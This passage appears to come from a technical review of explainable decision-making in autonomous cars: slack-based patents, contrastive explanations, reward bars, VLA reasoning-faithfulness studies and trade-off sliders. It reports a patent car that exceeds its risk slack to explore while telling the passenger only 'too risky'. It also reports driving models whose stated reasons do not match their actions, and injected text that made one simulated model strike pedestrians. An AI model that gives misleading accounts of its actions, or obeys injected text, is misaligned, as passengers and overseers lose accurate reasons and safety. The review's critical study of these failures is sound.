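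These marks determine what a slack of 0.1 means. The application describes the slack on risk as an allowable likelihood of reaching any risky situation. That is correct if the car can reach at most one risky situation per crossing and the mark is always −1, because the expected total (ignoring discounting) is then minus the probability. A companion patent, *Learning safety and human-centered constraints in autonomous vehicles* (2023), allows graded marks, such as −3 for very risky behaviour. Grading makes sense because some conflicts are worse than others, but it means the user's 0.1 is no longer a probability. A 4 percent chance of a −3 lowers the expected total by 0.12, which exceeds a slack of 0.1, while a 9 percent chance of a −1 lowers it by only 0.09, which is allowed.

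### How far an edit reaches

An edit applies to only one type of scene, because the car in these designs has a separate model for each type, such as an intersection, a pedestrian or a lane change, and each model can have its own objectives. Increasing the slack on risk at intersections, for example, would not affect lane changes. This partly answers how widely the car should apply a correction, but a category such as "intersections" is still broad, and the user may have had one quiet junction in mind.

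The effect of an edit is also harder to predict when several models are active at once. Suppose the car takes the most cautious recommendation, as the 2017 prototype did. After the edit, the intersection model recommends edging forward, but the pedestrian model still recommends stopping, so the car stops. The user sees no change and may increase the slack further. The larger slack then takes effect at the next junction without a pedestrian.

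The time needed to solve the model again also limits when an edit can help. In the companion patent's procedure, the car can show the user questions about comfort, risk, time and social acceptability on a touchscreen. The software then converts the answers into scores for actions, solves the model and updates the policy. This suits someone in a parked car, or a passenger thinking about later junctions, better than someone who wants a different action now.

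### Explaining a stop by the slack that going would violate

The 2021 application derives explanations from the same filter that selects the action. In its example, a cyclist is in the intersection, and the car can go (pass on the left at normal speed), edge past, or stop. Risk comes first, preferred behaviour second and time third, with a slack of 0.1 between risk and preferred behaviour and 0.7 between preferred behaviour and time. Only stopping passes the risk objective, so the car stops and the two lower objectives don't affect the choice.

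If the user asks for an explanation, the software checks whether going against each objective would violate a slack. In this scene, it would violate the slack on risk, so the car displays a message that the situation was too risky for it to go.

This explanation uses the same values and slacks that the planner used to choose the action. Unlike a heat map drawn on a camera image, it doesn't depend on a separate guess about what the planner was doing. It is faithful as long as the car selects its actions by the filter alone.

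The explanation also helps the user find the right setting. The words "too risky" point the user to the slack of 0.1. Changing the 0.7 would make no difference for this cyclist, because only one action is left by the time the planner applies it. The explanation doesn't show how much the slack would have to change, though. If stopping had a risk of 0 and going a risk of 0.4, as in the junction example, going would pass only with a slack of at least 0.4.

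Edging past might need much less slack. If its risk were 0.15, a slack of 0.15 would allow it, but the user wouldn't learn this because the procedure in the application tests only the option of going. Someone who wanted the car to creep forward would get an answer about passing at normal speed. With only three actions, the software could easily test both rejected ones and report the one that needs less slack.

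The test may also find no violated slack, because an action can satisfy every slack and still lose to one that does better on the lowest-priority objective. The correct explanation is then that the chosen action did better on that objective, for example by being quicker. An interface that only reports violated slacks would have nothing to display in this case.

"Too risky" doesn't identify what made the situation risky. A related patent, *Explainability of autonomous vehicle decision making* (Wray, Witwicki and colleagues, 2023), builds an explanation from descriptions of the action, the model that recommended it and one feature of the situation as that model represents it. For example, the explanation might be that the car is stopping because of its model for cyclists, since a cyclist may cross from the right. This tells a passenger which road user mattered but not which objective did, so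 the two explanations work well together. The software also needs to identify which model determined the action for the slack test, because when several models are active, it has to test going against the ranking in that one.

### An explanation that leaves out exploration

*Learning safety and human-centered constraints in autonomous vehicles* repeats the cyclist scene with the same three objectives and slacks. Again, only stopping passes the first two objectives, but this time the car edges past the cyclist. The stated reason is that the situation was safe enough for an exploratory action, which would give the car data about situations with a bicycle on its right. If the user asks for an explanation, the car displays the same message as before, that the situation was too risky for it to go.

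The message correctly describes going as too risky, but it omits that, to collect data, the car took an action that its slack had ruled out. A passenger who reads "too risky" will assume that the car was being careful, and has no way of learning that it came closer to the cyclist than the ranking allows.

Elsewhere, the same patent describes a better explanation, in which the car reports that it was exploring and names the objective it was trying to learn about. Here, the car would report that it edged past to learn about risk near cyclists, although its normal ranking would have made it stop. Many passengers would object to that, and the cyclist might too. An interface that shows a slack of 0.1 as a limit on risk also needs to disclose when the car may exceed that limit.

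### Two readings of 0.7

In another pair of examples, the car ranks comfort above time, and the two documents give the slack value different meanings. In the 2021 application, the slack is the decrease in preferred behaviour that the user allows. At 0.1, the comfort objective allows edging and going, and the car edges. At 0.7, it also allows stopping, and the car stops. Wray and colleagues comment that the high value gives priority to time, so the car may take a more conservative action.

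The slack rule does not easily explain why a car that gives priority to time would stop. Under this rule, the car takes the quickest action that passes, and increasing the slack from 0.1 to 0.7 allows stopping without ruling out any other action. The car would switch from edging to stopping only if stopping got it across sooner. It edged at 0.1 when it could have gone, so edging must get it across at least as soon as going. With the junction delays used earlier, the car would go at both settings.

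The order of the times could be reversed if traffic blocked the far side, because a car that went too soon could get stuck in the middle and take longer than one that waited. But the example mentions no other traffic, and calling the stop "more conservative" suggests the inventors were thinking of caution rather than speed.

The application's own explanation procedure shows the problem. Going is among the actions that pass at 0.7, so it violates no slack. Time is the only remaining reason to reject it, so the car would have to tell its passenger that it stopped because stopping was faster.

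In the companion patent, a car with the same two objectives and a slack of 0.7 goes. This agrees with the slack rule, because edging and going both pass the comfort objective and going is normally quicker. But the patent's explanation wrongly treats the slack as a probability, with the car allowed to act in favour of time with a probability of 0.7 and in favour of comfort with a probability of 0.3. Such a car would choose between the two aims at random, whereas slack sets a fixed limit on the loss of comfort. The patent's conclusion that the high value gives priority to comfort doesn't fit those probabilities.

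| Source | Meaning of 0.7 | Actions that pass | Action taken | Objective the high value favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 application | Allowed decrease in comfort | Stop, edge, go | Stop | Time |
| 2023 companion patent | Probability of acting in favour of time | Edge, go | Go | Comfort |
| Slack rule | Allowed decrease in comfort | All actions within 0.7 of the most comfortable | The quickest of these | Time |

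The claims in the 2021 application, which define what the applicants want to protect, don't resolve the question. One claim selects the comfort action when the slack indicates a "high-risk behavior preference", and the next selects the time action when the slack indicates a low-risk one. Neither claim specifies which slack values count as high-risk. If large values do, a slack of 0.7 favours comfort, which contradicts the application's example.

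Drafting errors are the most likely cause. They would do no harm in a car whose software implements the slack formula correctly, since the formula has only one reading. But passengers would see a control set to 0.7 without the formula, and they could misread its effect, since even these documents, written with far more time and expertise than a passenger has, describe it in opposite ways.

A bare number is therefore a poor label for this control. A better label names the objective that gets worse and the one that improves, for example "accept a rougher ride to arrive sooner". It can also give an amount, in percentage points for risk or seconds for time. Comfort has no familiar unit, so the interface could show what the car would do at a typical junction, such as edging forward at one setting and going at the next. The user would then notice immediately if a higher setting did the opposite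 of what they expected.

Engineers can also check the direction of a control automatically. With two objectives, more slack on the first can never worsen the best achievable result on the second, because every policy that was allowed before is still allowed. A test program can increase the slack in small steps and raise an alarm if the expected delay ever goes up. The check doesn't work for the third objective in a longer ranking, because more slack on the first can make the result on the third worse.

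### Explanations for lane-level routes

The same inventors applied the idea to routes, where a passenger has more time to read an explanation. A lane-level route specifies the roads the car takes, the lanes it should use and where it should change lanes. *Explainability and interface design for lane-level route planner* (Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein, 2024) describes a planner that receives at least two objectives from the user and keeps the second within a slack of the first. The user can ask about an action along the route, and the explanation describes the extent of any violation of the slack. Nissan and the University of Massachusetts applied for the patent in March 2021. The US patent office granted it in April 2024 as US 11945441 B2, and the European Patent Office granted its own version that September.

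An explanation is more useful if it gives the amount by which a rejected option exceeded the limit, rather than just "too risky". In an invented example, a passenger ranks travel time first, with a slack of two minutes, and a smooth road second. The fastest route takes 20 minutes on a rough road, a smoother one takes 21.5 and the smoothest takes 24. The car chooses the 21.5-minute route. If the passenger asks why it didn't take the smoothest, the car answers that the route takes four minutes longer than the fastest, which is two more than the slack allows. The passenger then knows which setting to change and by how much, and can decide whether a smoother ride is worth the extra time.

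Planning a route involves more objectives than handling a junction. Wray, Witwicki and Zilberstein (2022), in *Learning in Lane-Level Route Planner*, list travel time, comfort, preferred speed, the car's competence on a given road or lane, and the points where it passes between geofenced areas. For electric cars they add battery efficiency and recharging stops. They argue that separate objectives let a user apply a preference to the specific objective it concerns. Someone who hates bumpy roads can change the comfort objective without changing the others. The route may still change in other ways, because a smoother road may also be longer or use more charge.

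Some lane changes will need an explanation other than slack. The planner accounts for the probability that a lane change fails, for instance because traffic is too dense. Suppose the car moves into the exit lane early and loses 20 seconds behind a lorry. Waiting would have avoided that delay but added a 10 percent chance of missing the exit and losing five minutes. The expected loss from waiting is 30 seconds, so moving early is better on time alone, without using any slack. The passenger sees only the lorry, so they need to be told that the car moved early to avoid the risk of missing the exit.

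Wray and colleagues point out that an ordinary navigation system takes at least several seconds to find a new route, and that an autonomous car can't stop in place while it waits. Their planner therefore prepares in advance for failures such as a missed exit. But a missed exit complicates any statement about slack. If it adds five minutes to the 21.5-minute route, the trip takes 26.5 minutes, which is 4.5 minutes over the 22 that the passenger agreed to. Compared with the fastest route still open after the missed exit, the car may be well within its slack. An explanation of how far the car exceeded the slack has to specify which comparison it uses, and passengers will probably expect the one they agreed to at the start.

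## Explaining a choice by comparing it with its alternatives

A planner that uses slack can explain why it rejected an option by naming the limit that option would have exceeded. A planner that minimises a weighted sum has no such limit, and telling passengers that one plan had the lowest total means little to them. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a method that computes other plans a reasonable person might have wanted and describes what each would gain and lose. The paper's example is a robot that delivers packages inside a building, but the method suits any MDP whose cost is a weighted sum, which could include a model of the car at the junction.

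### From a weighted sum to a sentence

In Sukkerd and colleagues' example, a robot has to arrive soon, avoid hitting obstacles and stay out of people's way. It can drive at full or half speed, and its map marks obstacles as sparse or dense and areas as public, semi-private or private. The engineer keeps a separate function for each objective, based on features with plain names, such as the length of a path segment or the type of area around a location.

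The software then computes the expected cost of the chosen policy π on each objective alone:

J<sub>i</sub>(s) = c<sub>i</sub>(s, π(s)) + Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′ | s, π(s)) J<sub>i</sub>(s′)

Here c<sub>i</sub> is the amount that one step adds to objective i, and the sum averages over the possible next states. The planner minimised a weighted total of these quantities, so the explanation consists of parts of the planner's score. For the robot, these quantities might be ten minutes of travel and 0.8 expected collisions.

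Intrusiveness has no natural unit, unlike travel time or collisions. An engineer can assign penalties, such as 1 for a semi-private area and 3 for a private one, but a total of 3 could then mean one private office or three semi-private rooms. The explanation therefore gives counts of events, for example that the robot will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two. An explanation of a car's choice could describe comfort the same way, by giving the number of firm brakes and sharp swerves.

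To find an alternative, the software picks one objective and sets an upper limit on it, θ<sub>i</sub> = J<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>i</sub>, where δ<sub>i</sub> is the required improvement. It then solves the planning problem again under that limit, keeping the original weights on the other objectives and putting only a small weight on objective i. Because the limit already guarantees the improvement, the remaining weights serve to select the plan that worsens the other objectives least. Repeating this for each objective produces at most one alternative per objective.

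At the junction, stopping has a risk of 0 and a delay of 12 seconds, edging forward has 0.08 and 7 seconds, and going has 0.4 and 4 seconds. With a weight of 30 on risk, the car edges forward. Searching for an alternative with less delay yields going, and searching for one with less risk yields stopping. The template of Sukkerd and colleagues then gives an explanation like this: "I could cross three seconds sooner by going. However, this would raise the chance of a conflict by 32 percentage points. I decided not to do that because the time saved is not worth the extra risk." A matching message covers stopping, which would remove the risk but take five seconds longer.

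Together, the two messages imply that the weight on risk is between 9.375 and 62.5 seconds per conflict, the range in which the car edges. A passenger who has never seen the weight can still judge whether the car's trade-off between time and risk is roughly right.

If the planner finds no plan that improves an objective, the message says that the objective is already at its best possible value. A passenger who wanted a safer crossing then learns that no setting would have provided one.

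### Choosing an alternative that people can tell apart

The size of δ<sub>i</sub> determines which alternative the passenger sees. Suppose edging takes 11 seconds instead of 7, so the car stops. If δ is half a second, the search for less delay returns edging, which saves one second and adds 8 points of risk. If δ is five seconds, it returns going, which saves eight seconds and adds 40 points. A one-second difference at a junction is hard to notice, and Sukkerd and colleagues warn that contrasts between nearly identical plans may not help people understand the trade-off.

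However, the small δ reveals an option that cannot be selected with any weight. An interface that shows alternatives found this way needs a control that can select them, such as slack.

A large δ can set a limit that no action meets, such as a 2-second limit on delay in this example. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore let the planner miss the limit and incur a penalty, as long as the result is no worse than the original plan. The penalty needs tuning. Ignoring the small weight on delay, the planner here chooses to go if the penalty is above 1.5 points per second of violation. If the penalty is lower, it chooses to stop, which is the plan the search was meant to improve on. Sukkerd and colleagues leave the choice of limit and penalty open, but suggest that the limit could come from a user's question. For example, a user might ask, "Could we have crossed five seconds sooner?"

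The method also rules out the random plans that a constrained MDP can produce. Sukkerd and colleagues argue that a plan someone carries out once should not depend on chance. Forcing a single action in each state requires yes-or-no variables, which make the optimisation harder, so in a large model the comparison may not be ready until after the ride.

A passenger may still ask why three seconds are not worth 32 points. An explanation built from the template repeats the weighting without the reasons for it, because whoever set up the planner chose the weights.

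### What people did with the comparison

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant received a price list representing a user's preferences, such as one dollar per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's proposed route was the best available at those prices. The robot had planned with the same preferences in half of the scenarios and with different ones in the other half.

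Everyone saw the route on a map with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. One group also saw the contrastive explanation, with one to three alternatives. The researchers excluded seven people who gave invalid answers to check questions and analysed 297 answers, three from each of the remaining 99 participants.

The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with the explanation (95 percent interval 2.03 to 7.12). Odds are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so the probability itself rose by a smaller factor. The regression coefficients imply roughly these results for a typical participant and question.

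| Scenario | Without the comparison | With the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Robot shares the user's preferences | 68% correct, confidence 2.83 | 89% correct, confidence 3.25 |
| Robot has different preferences | 44% correct, confidence 2.82 | 75% correct, confidence 3.24 |

In the top row, the odds rise from about 2.1 to 8.1, but the probability rises by a factor of only 1.3. The paper's discussion incorrectly states that people with explanations were 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which is impossible because 3.8 times 68 percent is far more than 100 percent. The gain is still large where people most need it, when the robot's preferences differ from their own. In those cases, people without the explanation were correct less than half the time.

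Participants' confidence, on a scale from 0 to 4, was practically the same whether or not the robot shared their preferences. The explanation raised it by 0.42 in both cases (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.74). The researchers also combined correctness and confidence in a score from −4 to +4, which rewards confidence in a right answer and penalises it in a wrong one. When the robot's preferences differed from the participant's, the fitted score was about −0.2 without the explanation and 1.5 with it.

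It is less clear which part of the explanation helped. People who saw the alternatives could calculate a total for each one and compare them, while the others had to imagine a better route and guess how many collisions it would involve. A plain table of the same alternatives might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not test this.

Assigning preferences to participants also made their task easier than a passenger's. They could use a calculator, and all had passed a test on applying a price list. A passenger has to decide what a smoother ride or a smaller risk is worth before a comparison is useful, and people may do this inconsistently. The study is good evidence that contrasts help people check a plan against known preferences, but it leaves open whether contrasts help people work out what they want.

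The alternatives can also miss the plan a user would like best, because the software improves one objective at a time and uses the robot's own weights for the rest. For example, someone who cares little about intrusiveness but a lot about both time and collisions may prefer a route that none of the three searches returns.

### Splitting the score of one action

Reward decomposition explains a single action without a second planning run. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) split a learning agent's reward into meaningful types, and the agent learns a separate prediction for each. An action's total value is the sum of these predictions. A chart with one bar for each type lets a person quickly compare two actions.

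With a weight of 30 at the junction, edging has bars of −2.4 for risk and −7 for delay, and going has −12 and −4. Edging is better by 9.6 points on risk and worse by 3 on delay. Such a chart becomes hard to read with eight or ten objectives, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimum sufficient explanation, which keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the advantage in risk alone is enough, so if the car also scored comfort and courtesy and both favoured edging, the explanation could omit them.

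A passenger who asks why the car didn't go may be thinking of a different way to make the whole crossing, but the bars show the effect of changing one move and then letting the car drive as normal. Sukkerd and colleagues say this one-move comparison is the main difference from their method, which contrasts complete policies.

Bars also hide the units of each objective, as a weighted sum does. An interface could print "32 percentage points" on the bar instead, but then its length would no longer be comparable with that of a bar in seconds.

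In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested the bars on 124 people without expertise in machine learning. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and were split into four groups, which saw reward bars, heat maps of what influenced the network, both, or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group with no explanation. Software can draw a separate map for each bar, so in a car, one map could mark what raised the predicted risk and another what raised the predicted delay. But people have more time to study a chart during a game than at a junction, so these results apply better to engineers and to reviews after the ride.

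### Causes and purposes of a manoeuvre

Passengers may want to know what on the road made the car act before they care about its objectives. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives one definition of such a cause. It classes a visible road user or object as active if removing it from the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. An object is dormant if it has no effect now but could gain one through a single change within half a second, and otherwise it is a distractor. A cyclist who makes the car wait is active, a pedestrian standing at the kerb may be dormant, and a van parked on the far side is a distractor.

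An explanation that follows this definition leaves out the van, however prominent it is in the camera image. Software that drafts such judgements is still unreliable. Chembu and colleagues had a large language model label the causes in 3,189 driving scenes, and human reviewers corrected 46 percent of the results. Nine in ten corrections changed the causal status of something, most often from cause to distractor. The researchers acknowledge that imperfect prompts may be partly responsible.

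The removal test identifies the cyclist but not the purpose of stopping. In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a summary of doctoral research presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, Montese (2026) argues that an explanation should cover purpose as well as cause and should work as a conversation, with answers that are short, reliable and relevant to the question. In Montese's example, a car is changing lanes when another vehicle cuts in, and the car brakes hard and stops. It could instead have slowed gently, or kept its speed on the chance that the other driver would yield.

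Montese's method uses observed driving and needs no access to the planner. It groups situations into states and records how often the car takes each action in each state and what happens next. An engineer lists possible desires, such as letting a pedestrian cross, and defines each as an action in certain states. The car's "intention" towards a desire is the probability that, from its present state, it will reach one of those states and take that action. The method explains a stop by identifying the desire that stopping served and towards which the car had a high intention, such as avoiding a collision.

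This number depends on both what the car tends to do and what the road allows. Suppose a car slows for a cyclist 90 percent of the time, the cyclist then crosses half the time, and the car always waits for a crossing cyclist. Its intention to let the cyclist cross is 0.45. A less considerate car that slows only 45 percent of the time, for cyclists who then always cross, also has an intention of 0.45. Montese is adding a second quantity, the highest intention the car could reach if it chose every action to let the cyclist cross. In this invented example, that maximum is 0.5 for the considerate car and 1 for the other, so it distinguishes the two.

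The next step is to explain how the car prioritizes its goals. According to Montese, earlier methods of this kind, including *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024), assume a single goal or only the most probable ones. The planned explanation for the hard stop is that the car first meant to change lanes and stay safe, believed it could do both, and put safety first when the other vehicle appeared. This identifies what the car gave up, but it doesn't explain why the car braked hard, because slowing gently would also have meant abandoning the lane change. Comparing the hard stop with gentle braking would explain it, if the software could estimate how much risk the harder stop avoided.

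Montese knows of no method in the field that handles several intentions at once. That claim is fair for explanations inferred from behaviour, but planners that store their objectives separately can already explain conflicts between them by contrasting the plan with other plans or by citing a violated slack.

### When a stated reason matches the computation

An explanation can accurately describe a planner's computation and still be wrong about what happens on the road. If the planner's model underestimates how often cyclists swerve, the bars and contrasts in the explanation will reflect the same error.

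Reward bars are faithful when the car takes the action whose bars have the largest sum. In the contrastive template, "I decided not to do that" suggests that the planner considered going and rejected it, but the software searched for that alternative only afterwards. The comparison of totals is still true because the chosen plan has the lowest weighted cost. A more careful wording would be that going scores worse under the car's current settings.

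An explanation inferred from driving records offers less assurance, because the method would attribute the same purpose to any two cars with the same records. In a city where most cyclists wear yellow jackets, for example, a car that stops for cyclists could leave the same records as one that stops for anything bright yellow.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) defines a strict test for cars that write out their reasoning. If someone overwrites the stated decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, and the camera images must not be able to restore the original plan by another route. Faithful reasoning has to match the car's driving, but a match doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful, because the car may produce both independently from the same images.

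### Driving models that write their own reasons

That test matters for vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and output both a text about the scene and a path for the car. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, for instance, write one sentence giving a manoeuvre and its cause, such as slowing down because the light ahead is red. Nothing in the training guarantees that this text explains the path, even though it reads like an explanation. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some designs derive text and path from shared visual features without making the path depend on the text, so the text may explain the action only after the fact.

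Foutter and colleagues used 200 samples to compare an Alpamayo model before and after further training by trial and error. The training often improved the path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is not evidence of better explanations.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, changed the text directly in the CARLA simulator. A model called ORION looked reliable at first, because its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold speed matched its driving in 74 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the scene and distance. But the text affected ORION's planned path regardless of what the text meant. Inserting a text that had once accompanied braking shortened the path by 0.44 metres on average. Inserting the same words in shuffled order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres.

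Alpamayo 1.5 showed the reverse. Its text often didn't match its driving, partly because the text still called for braking after the car had slowed to a crawl. Yet inserting a sentence about a stopped car made it brake on an empty road, and after 5.9 seconds it was 20 metres behind its position in a run without the inserted sentence. An instruction to accelerate lengthened its planned path.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran a related test of four models on recordings of real driving. They edited each model's text, subtracted the effect of merely paraphrasing it, and compared the remaining shift in the path with the shift from blanking the cameras. The table gives the remaining shift as a percentage of the camera shift, calculated from their results.

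| Model | Deleting the text | Strongest change of meaning | Stated left or right matches the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19–26% | 8–10% | 89–93% of cases |
| ORION | 7% | 4% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo R1 | 7% | 15% | 49% of cases |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 46% of cases |

Both studies find that how well a model's text matches its driving is a poor guide to how much the text influences the driving. AutoVLA does what its text describes, but its driving depends more on having some text than on most of what the text says. The meaning of the text affects driving more in Alpamayo 1.5 than in any other model in the table, yet the direction it states matches its driving no better than a guess would. An evaluator who checked only whether text and driving agree would therefore misjudge which model's driving depends more on what its text says.

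The 46 percent figure may be too harsh. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by which side the path ended on, so a car that nudged left within its lane on a right-hand bend would count as going right. The examples they show from Alpamayo 1.5 are small nudges of this kind. The 19 percent figure is not obviously too low either, because the edited texts contradicted what the cameras showed, and a safe car should resist false text.

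Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons and its path didn't change, which seems to conflict with both studies. However, their probe covered only one scene, while Nguyen and colleagues repeated theirs over two routes with several random seeds. The strength of the visual evidence may also explain part of the difference. In Nguyen and colleagues' trials, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time when no false text was inserted. When they inserted text claiming that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four, but it always stopped for a car that blocked the lane.

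Those crashes show the risk of a faithful explanation. If the text steers the car, an error in the text can become a driving error. Text that doesn't affect the driving avoids this risk, but it doesn't give the passenger the real reason for the car's action. The simulator probably exaggerates the effect, because Alpamayo learned from real images and may rely less on its vision in CARLA. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper bounds.

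*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5 and found a third of the texts unreliable, mostly because they described something the cameras didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Texts about keeping the lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, and texts about changing lanes in 16 of 42. The path failed to carry out the stated manoeuvre for 26 of the 100 reliable texts, so only 74 of the 150 texts were both reliable and followed. The sample deliberately covered many kinds of scene, so the results on ordinary roads may be better.

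A mismatch between text and path can serve as a warning, even if nobody knows which is wrong. Yu and colleagues judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe, against 2 of the 74 that matched. They built a monitor that compares text and path while the car drives. It worked best when it received the path relative to the lane, because following a bend then no longer looked like a lane change, but false alarms remained common. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) reports that disturbances to the camera images shifted Alpamayo R1's path 5.3 times as far when they also changed its stated reason. This makes the text useful as a warning, but it doesn't show that the text faithfully explains the path, because fog can affect the two separately.

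Foutter and colleagues try to improve the text during training by rewarding a model when a second network finds that its scene description, justification, decision and path fit together. By their measure, faithfulness was 4 percent higher than with training that rewards agreement between text and action, and 18 percent higher than with training on path error alone. The reward still measures consistency, which they themselves treat as insufficient.

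Even a faithful sentence of this kind leaves out the trade-off. "Stop to yield to the cyclist" gives a manoeuvre and its cause, but not the option the car rejected or the time it lost by stopping. Asking the model for a comparison is risky. Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models on questions about causes and changed circumstances, and the weakest part of all 13 models' written reasoning was recognising what the answer depended on. UniDrive-VLA predicted recorded paths best, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but its error was 2.90 metres when a question changed the scene. However, the paths treated as correct for the changed scenes were synthetic.

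Rerunning the model is a more dependable way to answer a "what if" question than relying on its text explanation. Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason, then ran the model again. The new texts no longer mentioned the object, but the new paths did not always match the manoeuvre in the text. After a ride, the same procedure could show a passenger how the car would have driven without the cyclist, using the second path instead of the model's text. It couldn't show how much four seconds of waiting lowered the risk, because the models tested output a path and a text, with no separate value for risk or time.

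## Sliders, palettes and other controls for stating a trade-off

A passenger who learns that going would have saved three seconds but added 32 percentage points of risk may still want a different balance and need a way to state it. Few people can put a number on a weight or a slack, so researchers have built controls that use colours, sliders, buttons or conversation instead. They tested most of these on robots or film recommendations, and only a few in simulated cars. Each control also needs a rule that turns the person's input into one of the available options, and a bad rule can make even an easy-to-use control work poorly.

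### Mixing adverbs like paint

*Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2017) describes four interfaces for sending a robot across a map with obstacles and enemies. The robot can travel quickly (by a short path), stealthily (out of the enemies' sight) or safely (away from obstacles). A planner first computes a set of Pareto-optimal paths, and the map shows them all in grey. In three of the interfaces, the user states a mix of the three adverbs and the software highlights the path that best matches it.

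The palette shows each adverb as a dab of colour, and the person blends adverbs by dragging dabs onto a white area. An adverb's share of the blend is its share of the drags, so one drag each of "quickly" and "safely" gives an even blend, and a 90/10 blend takes ten drags. Earlier blends stay on the screen so the person can return to them.

The slider version has three sliders, for safety, speed and stealth, whose values always add up to 100. Raising "safely" from 34 to 60 lowers the other two from 33 to 20 each, and the highlighted path changes as the slider moves. Linking the sliders shows that more of one thing means less of another, but it also spreads the loss over the other two, so someone who would give up stealth but not speed has to make a second adjustment.

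The triangle, which Shaikh and Goodrich call a prism, has an adverb at each corner, so it can't include a fourth objective. The position of the mouse sets the balance among the three. With the waypoint interface, people draw their own path by placing points on the map, and graphs compare it with the planner's best and worst paths for each adverb.

### From a mix to a path

Path length, visibility to enemies and closeness to obstacles have different units, so the software rescales them. On each objective, the best of the Pareto-optimal paths gets a payoff of 1 and the worst gets 0. Each path then has a payoff vector p, and the person's mix is a vector h. The software selects the path with the highest cosine similarity:

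cos(h, p) = (h · p) / (|h| |p|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The length of the vectors makes no difference.

The same rule could choose the car's action at the example junction. After rescaling, stopping has a payoff of 0 for quickness and 1 for safety, edging has 0.625 and 0.8, and going has 1 and 0. With a single slider between quickness and safety, the car goes if the share of safety is below about 33 percent, stops if it is above about 74 percent, and edges in between.

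The one advantage of cosine matching over a weighted sum is that it can select options that no weight can. If edging takes 11 seconds, for example, the car still edges when the share of safety is between about 46 and 93 percent. Cosine matching can select every Pareto-optimal option because each one matches its own direction perfectly and no two share a direction. If two did, the one with the longer vector would beat the other.

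The rescaling is a problem when one setting has to serve for many decisions. If a junction offers only stopping and going, their payoffs are always 0 and 1, so the car goes whenever safety has less than half of the mix. This holds whether going saves eight seconds or half a second, and whether the extra risk is 40 percent or one in a million. The robot's user can see the highlighted path and change the mix before the robot moves. But a car that applied one mix to every junction would trade risk for time at a different rate each time without the passenger knowing.

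### What the 90 percent means

Shaikh and Goodrich recruited 24 people, all but one of them university students. After a 19-minute tutorial video and some practice, each person used every interface on easy and hard tasks, which were given as commands in plain English. One easy command was to reach the goal as quickly as possible, and one hard command was to hide from the enemy and keep away from buildings, however long the path. Participants typed the number of the highlighted path and got no feedback on whether it was right.

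The palette, sliders and triangle each reached at least 90 percent accuracy, with no significant differences between them. People answered about equally fast with the palette and the sliders, and reported similar workload on a NASA questionnaire. The triangle took longer and was more demanding, although Shaikh and Goodrich had expected it to be among the best. They suggest people couldn't tell where to click. Waypoints were the slowest and least accurate because people had to plan a path and judge its trade-offs at the same time. Participants ranked the palette as the easiest to use, followed by the sliders, the triangle and the waypoints.

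The accuracy figure is less impressive than it looks. It is the cosine similarity between the mix in the command and the mix the person chose, and the software starts with equal shares of all three adverbs. That untouched mix already scores about 82 percent if the command calls for half quick and half safe, and 58 percent if the command names only one adverb. The hard example names two adverbs and the easy one names one, so doing nothing scores better on the hard task. This may partly explain why difficulty had no measurable effect on accuracy.

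A high score also doesn't guarantee the right choice. A mix of 70 percent quick and 30 percent safe scores 93 percent against a command for half quick and half safe. At the junction, that mix would make the car go instead of edging forward, which carries five times the risk. The share of people who picked the right path would have been more informative, but the paper doesn't report it.

The participants also knew what to aim for, since a command for "a quick and safe path" makes it almost obvious which sliders to move. The study therefore shows that people can translate a stated intent into slider settings. A passenger has to form the intent first, and the robot's user also had a whole map to look at.

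### When "I don't care" becomes "as little as possible"

Cosine matching can also misread a person who is indifferent to an objective. Suppose someone wants half quickness and half safety and doesn't care about stealth, so the mix is (0.5, 0, 0.5). The planner offers two paths with these invented payoffs:

| Path | Quick | Stealthy | Safe | Cosine similarity | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
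| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

A weighted sum ranks path A above path B because A is much quicker and only slightly less safe. Cosine matching selects B because path A's stealth moves A's vector away from the person's chosen mix. The method therefore treats not caring about stealth as wanting little of it. To get path A, a person who doesn't care about stealth would do best to give it about 35 percent of the mix.

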